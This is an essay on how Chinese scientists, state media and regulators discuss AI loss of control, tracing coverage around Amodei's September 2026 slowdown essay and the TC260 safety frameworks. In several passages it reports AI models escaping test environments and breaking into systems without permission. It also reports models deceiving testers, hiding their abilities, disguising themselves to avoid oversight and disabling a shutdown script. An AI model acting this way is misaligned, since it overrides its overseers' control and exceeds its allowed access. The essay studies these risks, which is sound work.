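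Zhang was talking about neural networks that produce false or biased text when users want something else, and that attackers can easily fool. This is a more ordinary problem than a machine that resists being switched off, although his wording sounds more alarming than anything Huang or Zhou has said. Chinese writers have no agreed term for the difference. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), finds no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. People generally use the phrase for any failure to reach whatever they mean by control. It is much clearer than *anquan*, but readers still need the context to know which problem a speaker means.

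Zhang has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and said that if machines become more intelligent than people, "we will lose control over them". He wants governments to restrict such machines. But he also thinks that a machine can't become intelligent while completely obeying people, because it needs "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". If he is right, every advance in intelligence reduces control, and the two can't simply rise together as Zhou's law requires.

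He gives no date for superintelligence, but at Wuzhen he said that deepfake fraud was already a significant danger. He dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons. He recommended laws and public pressure to counter deliberate abuse. To prevent accidents, he called for thorough testing and supervision from research through to use.

Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells technology for protecting AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress their weaknesses. That incentive is most relevant to his warnings about deepfakes and attacks, which customers can buy protection against. It explains little of what he says about superintelligence, because no product can yet guard against that.

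### Wu Hequan and machines without minds

Huang's 2021 paper and Zhang Bo's warnings both link the worst danger to consciousness. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, instead emphasizes the limits of large models. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), excerpts from an interview with the newspaper China Economic Times, he says that they are "essentially language models" that use statistics to produce the most probable output. He also says that they have no genuine understanding of the physical world and that they hallucinate.

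Wu worries about agents, which connect such models to databases, apps and other tools and let them act. He says agents can pick up false information and reason badly from it, interfere with one another, and exceed their authority by acting without human approval. A hacker who took over an agent could reach everything connected to it. He also worries about private data, and about who would be liable for an agent's mistakes when the cause might be its training, tools or memory, or a vague instruction.

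He wants strict limits on what an agent may do with money or private data, and a record of everything it does. He also wants users to start agents on simple tasks and give them more authority only as trust grows. Users can also tell an agent to propose a plan and leave the decision to a person.

Wu doesn't mention extinction in the excerpts, and by "control" he seems to mean something like good management here. But an agent can exceed its permissions without having a mind. When OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026, people treated it as a loss of control without having to settle whether the models were conscious. The problem that worries Zeng and Yao can therefore arise even if Wu is right to take a modest view of what models are. His view mainly affects how far he expects the problem to go.

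Another engineering academician, Wu Jiangxing, treats anquan chiefly as a condition for selling AI. According to Global Times, he told a cybersecurity meeting in Chengdu in January 2026 that the country that spreads AI through its economy most efficiently will win the AI competition, and that a lack of trust is an obstacle. He said the public must know that AI is safe before it will dare to use it, and power companies and banks must know the consequences of a mistake. He traced the problem to flaws in the underlying computers and to hallucinations, which he said no one can eliminate. He was speaking to security engineers, which helps explain his focus on these dangers.

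### Zhang Hongjiang and Zheng Nanning

Zhang Hongjiang signed the first three IDAIS statements, but a search found no Chinese speech or interview in which he explains his own fears. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated a discussion in which he and Li Hang of ByteDance argued about business. Li thought Chinese companies would do well at applying AI, as they had with the mobile internet. Zhang disagreed, saying that the goal is now AGI and that, because AGI is general, each new release from OpenAI puts some specialised companies out of business. He said "this time may be really different" and warned against assuming that China would catch up because it had done so before.

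Someone who believes this could conclude that China should be careful with such a powerful technology, or that it should hurry to develop it. Zhang's signatures suggest that he favors care, but in this exchange he was talking about competition, and from that alone he would seem interested only in keeping up.

Zheng Nanning, by contrast, has given a warning in a speech but is not known to have signed an IDAIS statement. According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly about the safety of the most advanced AI before July 2025. That month, three months after briefing the Politburo, he told the main forum of the World AI Conference that AI was beginning to improve itself. He said that once AI directs its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that countries or companies that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but will probably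 weaken human oversight. He covered all this on one slide of a talk about AI's evolution, but it was a warning about loss of control in the strong sense.

Gao's paper and Zheng's slide both count against the idea that only the scientists who sign international statements worry about AGI. Most of the others are more worried about the present:

| Person | Machines escaping control | Fraud, errors, leaks and attacks | How soon |
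|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | AGI with a will of its own; superhuman speed and knowledge | Floods of low-quality text | AGI around 2045 |
| Zhou Bowen | Self-replication, scheming, uncontrolled AI research | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | Safety already lags; no date for catastrophe |
| Zhang Bo | Machines more intelligent than people | Deepfake fraud, bias, attacks on models | Fraud and errors now; no date for superintelligence |
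| Zhang Hongjiang | Only in statements he signed | None found | None found |
| Zheng Nanning | AI that directs its own training | None found | Self-improvement already beginning |
| Wu Hequan | Agents that act without approval | Hallucination, hacking, loss of privacy | Now |
| Wu Jiangxing | None found | Flaws in computers, hallucination | Now |

The proposed remedies divide the same way. For fraud, errors and leaks, the speakers propose laws, permissions and audits that a ministry could introduce immediately. For machines that escape control, they mostly propose research, and only Huang has backed a pause. The practical measures in these speeches would do a good deal about deepfakes but very little about superintelligence.

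### Are the warnings a show for foreigners?

At a US congressional hearing in June 2025, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected that there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. Some people accept that Chinese scientists give warnings but suspect that China is pretending to care about safety so that others slow down. Logogram replies that the warnings appeared mostly on Chinese platforms, many of them in speeches that nobody promoted in English or in foreign media. Even if the warnings began as propaganda for foreigners, they have mainly influenced Chinese opinion.

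The dates support this, since neither Huang nor Liu and colleagues had much reason to write for show when they did. Huang wrote about the superbrain eight years before the first IDAIS meeting, and Liu and colleagues published their paper in 2021, when few foreign governments were discussing AGI.

Some of the best-known statements fit the argument less well. Foreign guests attended the Wuzhen forum where Zhang Bo spoke, and China Daily reported his warning in English the next day. Zhou launched his law at a conference with many foreign speakers and published it in English, and Xinhua Silk Road has promoted it abroad as a "Chinese solution". China clearly uses some of this work to improve its image. But the versions made for foreigners are milder and leave out the mention of extinction, which anyone trying to frighten American laboratories into slowing down would have kept.

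Scientists can also tailor what they say to an audience at home. A laboratory director who tells officials that safety research is far behind is asking for money, and Zhou's laboratory is one of the largest producers of that research in China. He may still be sincere, since people often choose work they think is important. BAAI does little safety research, so Huang has less to gain from his warnings, but he has also given up little by making them.

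A larger weakness in the argument is that the audience may be small. Logogram says that for Chinese people with a moderate interest in AI, these scientists are among the most prominent and authoritative voices on what it will do to society. That may be true, but those people would have to seek out the scientists' remarks. Huang's paper on AGI is in an engineering journal, Zhou's complaint is in a regulator's magazine, and Wu Hequan spoke to an economic newspaper. The newsletter doesn't say how many people read or heard any of the talks it cites. A government that wanted to keep the public calm could allow all of these statements, because engineers and officials need to know about the dangers and few other people would notice.

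## How Chinese television, newspapers and online outlets report AI warnings

Most people in China learn about AI from television, news sites and their phones, where editors decide which warnings to report, whom to quote and what to cut. A scientist who gives the same warning at home and abroad can seem less outspoken at home if editors ignore it or leave out its most serious parts.

### Four Western essays in Chinese

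AI Frontiers published the most detailed count of such decisions in May 2026. A researcher on a fellowship with the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays predicting superintelligence within a few years. One of the essays is by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic.

| Essay | Subject | Chinese sources | Share mentioning US-China competition | Likely readership |
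|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner | Keeping America ahead through an AI "Manhattan Project" | 13 | No separate figure | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | No separate figure | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A race to superintelligence between America and China | Over 20 | 60% | Over 1 million |
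| "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and how to defend against them | Over 20 | 18% | Over 1 million |
| All four | | 61 | 43% | |

The researcher classed 85 percent of the sources as neutral, meaning the writer took no position on Amodei's essay. A neutral summary could still be alarming. The day after the essay came out in January 2026, the WeChat account AI Era compared the power of AI to a sword of Damocles and described Amodei as "gentle and elegant". A user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

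Neutral coverage shows that editors found the essays interesting and safe to publish, but not that they or their readers believed them. The audience was also modest, with most of the sources drawing between 1,000 and 100,000 views and only six drawing more. The commentator Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, says 602 million people in China use generative AI. A million views, some of them from the same people, would come from less than 0.2 percent of that number.

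The researcher found only two sources with ties to the state: The Paper, which covered "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank, which discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". That count is probably a little low, because the 21st Century Business Herald, which the researcher groups with the technology and financial outlets, belongs to a state-owned media group in Guangdong. Still, commercial outlets and WeChat accounts published most of the coverage, as one would expect if officials had neither forbidden the essays nor wanted to promote them.

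### What the editors cut

Editors cut competition between the two countries most often from coverage of Amodei's essay. Assuming no source covered two essays, fewer than one in five sources on Amodei mentioned it, compared with roughly half of those on Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks. The reason may be that Amodei described the Communist Party itself as a threat, with a path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". It may also be a lack of space rather than politics. The race is central to the plot of "AI 2027", so a summary can hardly leave it out, whereas Amodei discusses several dangers and a writer short of space can drop one.

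According to AI Frontiers, the Chinese financial news service Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party. Lack of space can't explain the omission, and the translation kept his general argument about authoritarian governments misusing AI. Another outlet wrote about people misusing AI to seize power but didn't say that Amodei had the Chinese government in mind. AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" but removed everything about China.

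The researcher thinks that individual writers and editors made most of these cuts themselves. The originals are freely accessible in China, and some sources openly discuss the passages about China, which would be unlikely if the authorities had ordered the cuts. The researcher adds that readers of technology news may care more about new models than about geopolitics.

Some editors printed the criticism of China but distanced themselves from it. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代:AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), summarises an interview in which Amodei supported controls on chip exports to China and feared that authoritarian government combined with AI would produce a dystopia. It includes a note that he has never been very friendly to "the great power in the East" and that readers should judge for themselves. The same page gives his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI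 causes civilisation to collapse, without a similar note.

In all these cases, editors worried about passages on the Party and left those on the danger from machines unchanged. The study covers only foreign authors, so editors may treat Chinese scientists differently. Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao don't attack the Party, which gives editors less to cut. But printing a warning from a Chinese academician comes closer to endorsing it than printing the same warning from an American, which editors can present as foreign news.

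The method has other limits. A researcher who collects posts afterwards can't find those that platforms have already deleted, or learn which editors rejected an essay. Nearly all the sources are online texts, so the study doesn't cover television. Its conclusion that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about transformative AI also predates September 2026, when state media began to develop one.

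### The extinction warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him.

The Chinese website of Global Times reported this the next evening, citing the American news site Axios. It quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent. It quoted another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, as saying that the most senior employees tend to worry most. The report mentioned critics who think the companies are exaggerating to raise their value and attract favourable regulation, but added that Axios's reporters had found growing alarm inside the companies. It softened only the date, writing that AI could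 destroy humanity "within this decade" in the first sentence but "in the future" (将来) in the headline.

Guangming Online, the website of another party newspaper, reposted the report the following morning (Cowhig, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, 2026).

Around midday on 10 September Cailian Press, a financial news service in the same state-owned Shanghai group as The Paper, ran an article headed "Could AI destroy humanity? Experts issue one warning after another". It called the worry "somewhat extreme" but not new among researchers. It explained "p(doom)", Silicon Valley slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It gave estimates from Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and two other people in the West, and cautioned that such numbers are purely subjective. It named Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as signatories of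 the 2023 statement on extinction. It left out Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, who had also signed, which made extinction look like an American worry.

Global Times returned to the story on 11 September with a longer and, if anything, more alarming report by Liu Haoran. In Liu's version of Coxon's words, developers believe that AI *will* (会) cause human extinction before 2030, not that it could. Liu explained the alignment problem, described how some 700 AI agents had attacked the servers of Hugging Face, and reported a proposal by Bernie Sanders and other senators to ban superintelligence. He also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted development to slow down because nobody was ready for the consequences. Liu presented the American companies as being in a race they could not leave by themselves, and did not mention China.

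### The reply to Amodei

The next day Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow their most advanced development. Altman and Elon Musk soon endorsed it. But Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. He wanted a crackdown on "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the output of a stronger one. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", but accepted that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation.

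On 13 September Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the Chinese text, which Beijing Daily reposted that afternoon, Global Times said that Amodei wanted to hold China back first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. But it conceded that rapid progress had brought a "crisis of technological loss of control" (技术失控危机) for all of humanity. It used that danger to argue for including China, saying that shutting the country out would raise the "risks of loss of control", according to the translation in The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

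The same evening, Hu wrote that AI was becoming more self-aware and showed signs of betraying people, a more dramatic claim than most of the scientists have made. But he saw this as a fault of American AI, which he compared to an enormous brain with a feeble body, bored and looking for trouble. He argued that Chinese AI was healthier because it had work to do in factories, banks and hospitals. Nothing in the IDAIS statements supports this distinction, since their signatories warned about advanced systems in general. Putting AI to work can also increase the risk, because a model in a power grid can do more damage than one in a laboratory.

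On 13 September Hu ruled out the idea that Amodei had suddenly discovered a sense of responsibility to humanity. He was fairer to Amodei a day later. In *胡锡进:阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, Hu (2026) says he believes Amodei does want to reduce the risk, but also wants to turn the slowdown into a cage for China. He was responding to people in Chinese technology circles who had taken Amodei's side, and he called them friends he respected. Amodei's essay evidently had public supporters in China.

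On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan reports that the commerce ministry also replied to the essay.

Guo did not say whether he was objecting to Amodei's warnings about AI or to his warnings about China. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) presented his words as an objection to the warnings about China, as did Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), in the English edition of Global Times. Two days later, in the same newspaper, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) presented Guo's words as a response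 to the "slow down" narrative. A reader of that article would think the ministry had rejected any slowdown in AI, which goes further than Guo's quoted words.

Chen's article also suggests that Global Times had not turned against warnings about AI. Chen criticised Donald Trump for dismissing concerns about AI and wrote that no "winner" could escape the risks. The article listed recent evidence of danger, including four incidents in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests. On the same day, Global Times also criticised another American for how he proposed to deal with the danger.

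### After the official replies

Other outlets kept reporting the warnings. On 14 September Wall Street News published Long Yue's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a detailed account of an American television interview in which Amodei was asked whether AI could soon kill everyone. Amodei said people might not be able to switch off a sufficiently powerful model. Long explained Amodei's plan for outside inspectors inside AI companies without attacking his motives. The next day The Paper used the phrase "need to step on the brake" in a headline about the American laboratories. On 16 September Cailian Press reported that a former Google DeepMind researcher had also warned that AI could "kill all humans".

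A column on the technology site DoNews, *AI是《九阴真经》,但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, takes a position between Amodei's supporters and his critics. It compares superintelligence to a martial-arts manual in a Jin Yong novel that makes its owner unbeatable but can also drive him mad. In the novel, the master Wang Chongyang wins the manual in a contest and locks it away. The columnist considers the fear of AI well founded but argues that Amodei can't play Wang's part, because he sells AI for a living and his rivals don't accept him as a judge.

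On 1 October the website of People's Daily carried an article from Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, headlined "Loss-of-control incidents are frequent: does AI development need to slow down?" (失控事件频发,AI发展需要减速吗). It began with OpenAI's decision to suspend training of its newest model. The article shows that an official newspaper could treat a slowdown as an open question less than three weeks after the row over Amodei.

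One Chinese engineer did admit to censoring himself that month. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu of the AI company DeepSeek that spread widely in China. Liu wrote that AI might lead either to communism or to a world in which a few companies own everything. He stopped after a sentence on communism, worried that more "won't clear the censors". But he wrote freely about AI itself, saying he expected it to match him at his own job within a year and describing an industry "fixated on destroying themselves". He also said he did not trust Anthropic to share its technology.

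### A before-and-after test

These events come close to a natural experiment. Global Times covered the danger of AI destroying humanity just before and just after 12 September, and became hostile only when an American combined the warning with a plan to restrict China. Its reports of 9 and 11 September show that the subject was not taboo, and the fact that it did not attack Coxon suggests that it did not regard all such warnings as American scaremongering.

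At the time, three American security agencies had just accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, and Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September. The accusation is the less likely cause, because it came out on 8 September, before the neutral reports. The summit could have mattered more, since both governments had reasons to harden their public positions as it approached.

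Anthropic was also already unpopular in Beijing. On 13 August the official portal China.com.cn had published a commentary urging readers to beware of certain American companies that disturb global cooperation on AI for private gain. The commentary listed Anthropic among its keywords. Amodei runs the company, and Coxon had left and condemned it. Chinese editors might therefore have attacked anything Amodei wrote and welcomed anything that embarrassed him.

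The articles also differ in kind. The earlier ones are news reports based on foreign media, and many of the later ones are commentary or interviews with critics. A newspaper can report an American's warning and also condemn American policy without having changed its position.

Amodei called for a slowdown and for chip controls in the same essay, so his case alone can't show which of them caused the anger. Pachocki also wanted to slow AI down, but Liu Haoran reported this in Global Times without criticism, and Liu's article mentions no demand by Pachocki to restrict China. This suggests that the chip controls are the more likely cause, as does the article from Science and Technology Daily, though two examples are not many.

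The commercial outlets are a rough comparison group. Cailian Press carried extinction warnings both before and after the official replies. As a state-owned news service, it would have been among the first to obey if the authorities had ordered the media to drop the subject.

### Which experts appeared

The English edition of Global Times has quoted several critics of Amodei. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecommunications; Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei; and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University. Chen and Qi added a specialist in American studies, a telecoms analyst and two trade researchers. Of these seven, only Liu works on AI technology. He thought technology companies exaggerate how powerful and dangerous AI is in the short term, but said people should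 take long-term risks seriously.

Xiao, vice dean of Xue Lan's institute, argued that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese models. That argument is about his motives and doesn't settle whether he is right about the danger. Xue had spoken to People's Daily in July about loss of control. A newspaper could have called him to discuss the danger, though it had less reason to if it wanted to discuss American motives.

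One news search each for Xue and Zeng Yi found no comment from either on the controversy in September. A single search can easily miss a lecture, a WeChat post or a television appearance, so this is weak evidence that they kept quiet. The searches did not cover the other six people in the table at the start, so what they said, if anything, is unknown.

If the scientists chose to stay out of the debate, they had good reasons. Defending Amodei's slowdown would have looked like support for his chip controls, and attacking him would have undermined a warning they had signed. But editors may not have asked them. Foreign readers of Global Times that week heard mostly from telecoms and trade commentators, and not from the scientists who had warned about AI, so they could have concluded that Chinese experts had rejected the warnings.

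### A newspaper page and a television programme

Chinese outlets also cover AI risk when there is no dispute with the United States. On 24 July 2026, a week after Xi's speech in Shanghai, the overseas edition of People's Daily gave a full page to the ethics of AI. Reporter Wang Meihua interviewed three experts, none of whom is among the eight.

Wang first asked about the most prominent ethical challenges. Zhang Weiwei of the China Institute of International Studies mentioned privacy, biased algorithms and deepfakes, but said loss of control was the risk most worth guarding against. Her main example was autonomous weapons, where the problem starts when people hand the decision to kill to machines. Wei Kai, who heads an AI institute under the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, talked about fake content, emotional dependence on chatbots and people who stop thinking for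 themselves.

Liang Zheng of Tsinghua was the most direct about the risks from AI itself. In 2023 he told a Shanghai newspaper that there was no need to worry too much. Now he put loss of control first in his list of risks. He said that some models had shown signs of finding security flaws, launching attacks and even improving themselves, and that effective countermeasures were still lacking. He recommended research into how models work, along with red lines like those scientists drew around editing human embryos. He also criticised "certain Western companies" for building first and fixing problems later. Zhou Bowen had made the same complaint in the regulator's magazine a month earlier, but about AI companies in general and with China in mind.

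Most of the page is about other things, such as who pays when an AI agent deletes someone's emails, what schools should teach and how China helps poorer countries. In her own column beside the interviews, Wang chose to write about the danger of students letting AI do their thinking. A reader would have learned that experts worry about loss of control, but would probably have remembered the warning about students better.

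On television, the clearest example is a talk show on Dragon TV, Shanghai's satellite channel. At 22:30 on 19 August it broadcast a conversation between Xue and Yang Yudong, the editor-in-chief of Yicai. In its written summary, Yicai asks what people should do if AI evolves until they can no longer understand it or intervene, and says that this is "not science fiction". The first of the summary's three parts covers self-improving AI and how to stop it. The other two cover divided global governance, fraud, schooling and what makes people valuable. Yicai also mentions that Xue, a Chinese professor, was among those who signed the 2024 warning paper in *Science*.

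This shows that a Chinese broadcaster can discuss loss of control seriously on air. But a late-evening talk show on a Shanghai channel is very different from CCTV's evening news. It remains unknown which experts CCTV and Xinhua usually turn to on AI risk, and which dangers they name in their Chinese-language news. This lack of evidence doesn't prove that they avoid the subject.

### The IDAIS statements at home

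The same gap appears in the scientists' own statements. Gu's article for Global Times kept the Shanghai statement's claim about deception, while Yicai's English interview with Yao left it out. Two articles are too few to show a pattern, especially since they were written for different readers.

Most known Chinese accounts of the Beijing red lines come from institutes and the scientists themselves. One exception is Gu's loose description sixteen months later. It is unknown whether any Chinese newspaper reported the red lines when the scientists announced them in March 2024, or whether People's Daily, Xinhua or CCTV has ever reported either statement.

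The Sanders panel reached readers in China. AI Frontiers describes a prominent Chinese commentary, which several sites carried, about Sanders's fear of an existential threat and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. It emphasised the American senator rather than Xue and Zeng. Other outlets have put Chinese scientists first, as Guancha did with Zeng's warning in July.

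## What the authorities permit and what may go unsaid

Chinese officials have published warnings about AI escaping human control every September since 2024, so the subject is not forbidden. But it may be taboo for scientists to say that China should slow down, that the party-state might misuse AI, or that a particular Chinese company is reckless.

### Loss of control in official documents

The September warnings come from TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260's AI Safety Governance Frameworks are voluntary, though officials have turned parts of them into formal standards.

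TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks and puts "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last, just after AI's effects on attitudes to work, fertility and education. The official English text describes future machines that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". Six months earlier, the scientists in Beijing had set red lines against self-replication and power seeking. The drafters may have read their statement or used the same research.

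*AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the second version of the guideline was released on 15 September 2025, during National Cybersecurity Awareness Week. The drafters added a passage, which China Daily printed in English, saying that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence and then compete with people for control. They also added the principle 可信应用、防范失控 ("trusted application, preventing loss of control"). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that they proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, told Chinese readers that the new version had brought existential risks into policy.

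TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, treats as current some of the danger that earlier versions placed in the future. Its preface says that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势) as models learn and improve themselves recursively, and that the question of whether progress will outrun human foresight and control calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕). Like the IDAIS signatories in Shanghai a year earlier, the framework describes models that deceive testers, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. One model disabled its own shutdown script so that it could carry on working.

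The drafters also call for research on shared rules against "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险), but in the same paragraph they describe the innovative development of AI as the "first priority" (第一要务). A scientist can therefore find official support there both for raising the alarm about AI and for developing it quickly.

Foreign readers were probably not the main audience. Sheehan and Singer point out that TC260 released the second version at a domestic event, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and that the first version had quickly led to Chinese standards. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) takes the English text of the third version as a sign that it was aimed at the West, but TC260 had issued the earlier versions in English too.

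Academics have used even stronger language in Chinese journals. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), of Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote about AI's "existential risk" (生存性风险) and noted that some people expect AI to lead to human extinction. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains party officials, proposed planning for an AI "Chernobyl accident". Weng, who had a state research grant, chose a disaster that happened under a communist government.

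### How the leaders talk about control

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Thorbecke writes that Xi later made the same point to Donald Trump.

Officials quickly turned this into standard wording. Framework 3.0 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control"). The sentence appears almost word for word in a July commentary on the website of Qiushi, the party's theoretical journal.

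The idea is older than Xi's speech, however. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI already asked developers to keep AI under human control, and Singer and colleagues report that Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published them. When Xue says this today, he is repeating his own committee's position as well as Xi's.

Zhong Yan (2026) asks in the headline of the Qiushi commentary who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong recounts the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face and explains why a machine without malice could still do great damage while pursuing a narrow goal. Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control completely, along with the doubts of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Zhong concludes that more and more people see loss of control as a risk that "really exists" (真实存在).

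Zhong then says that refusing to develop or use AI is "absolutely not" (决不是) the answer, and faults American policy for putting too little emphasis on safety. A party website can evidently publish a warning that AI could escape control, as long as the warning comes with support for continued development and uses an American example.

State media also gave milder accounts of Framework 3.0 than its drafters did. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice on Xinhua's website, promises "safe and controllable" AI but leaves out the self-accelerating trend. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from CCTV's news app, leaves it out too. The experts in that report discuss polluted training data, hidden flaws in software and the duties of companies. The report uses the word "controllable" (可控) but not "loss of control" (失控).

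CCTV was a little more direct. In an interview on its programme News 1+1, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that AI agents now create risks in the physical world (reposted by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

Six weeks later, a Xinhua newspaper discussed the subject openly. Hu Naying (2026), who works on AI safety at the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), wrote that some advanced models had entered real systems during tests and disguised their identities to avoid oversight. CAICT had repeated such tests and found that some models attacked real systems under certain conditions. Hu wrote that although these incidents did not prove that AI in general was out of control (普遍失控) or conscious, safety measures were falling behind AI's abilities. The article is cautious about the evidence, as a scientist in any country might be, and gives more detail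 than CCTV's reports did.

### The security minister's six risks

The day before TC260 released Framework 3.0, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI in China Cyberspace, the magazine in which Zhou Bowen had criticised AI companies in June. Caixin, a financial news outlet, reported it the same evening. Chen Yixin names six risks:

1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten "political security" (政治安全), the political system and ideology.
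2. AI could make cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic. Chen names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies could collect more secrets, and Chinese users could leak them through foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a technological lead could hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms and outdated laws could disrupt the way society is governed.
6. AI could change the nature of war.

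Loss of control is not one of the six. Chen mentions the open-source agents that became popular in early 2026, but he worries that outsiders could operate them remotely or steal users' data. He treats AI mainly as a weapon or a source of leaks, and sees the danger as coming from whoever uses it.

The minister's omission of loss of control is weak evidence that he rejects the scientists' warnings, because a security minister can be expected to concentrate on spies and hostile states. He also asks for a comprehensive system to prevent AI risks, according to *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), China Daily's English report on the article. But the omission gives some idea of priorities in the ministry that would investigate a scientist accused of endangering the state. Cowhig, who introduced the article to English readers, gives the example of cheap, human-sounding propaganda that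 could threaten the party's hold on power.

### Rules that companies must follow

Political security also comes first in the rules that AI companies must follow. The internet regulator's 2025 standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least once a month and cover every language the service supports. The China Media Project reports that a model must meet the regulator's requirements and enter its register before it can legally launch in China.

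One of the bodies that drafted the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, which its publishers marketed as a supplement. According to these questions, a model should output that advocating human rights can threaten state power, that democratisation in Taiwan "undermines national unity", and that academic research or public art can count as terrorism or extremism.

The China Media Project tested Chinese chatbots on some of these subjects. When asked in English about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process". Zhipu's chief executive and chief scientist have signed IDAIS statements. They could sincerely worry about catastrophe while their company enforced the party's line, because the regulator treats both catastrophic risk and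 political control as anquan.

The government therefore compels companies to control political content but mostly advises them about loss of control. A company whose chatbot supported independence for Taiwan would face more immediate trouble than one that ignored the self-accelerating trend. Sheehan and Singer call political content the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules. However, Reuters reported that in May 2026 the regulator and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk in guidelines for AI agents and asked developers to be able to stop improper behaviour.

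### Conclusions that scientists avoid

Zeng Yi and Xue have come close to saying that China should slow down. Zeng has backed a pause, and Xue has told People's Daily readers that others are considering one, but both were speaking of AI development in general. No scientist in the Chinese-language interviews and articles described so far asks Chinese laboratories to stop while others continue.

Chinese scientists may simply disagree with the idea of their country pausing alone. A country that did so would give up its position without preventing the danger, and few American scientists ask America to do it. Chinese industry also favors faster development. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they can feel the risks that worry American companies. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI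 safety fears?* (2026), the analyst Lian Jye Su says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies.

The silence about misuse by the party-state is more complete. Chinese scientists and officials discuss misuse by criminals, terrorists and foreign governments, but none of those covered here has warned in Chinese that China's own government might use AI to tighten its control over people. Chinese editors cut the same point from Dario Amodei's essay. When nobody raises this subject in a country where AI already helps the police and censors, the more likely reason is that raising it is dangerous, though courtesy and specialisation can also explain why a computer scientist avoids politics.

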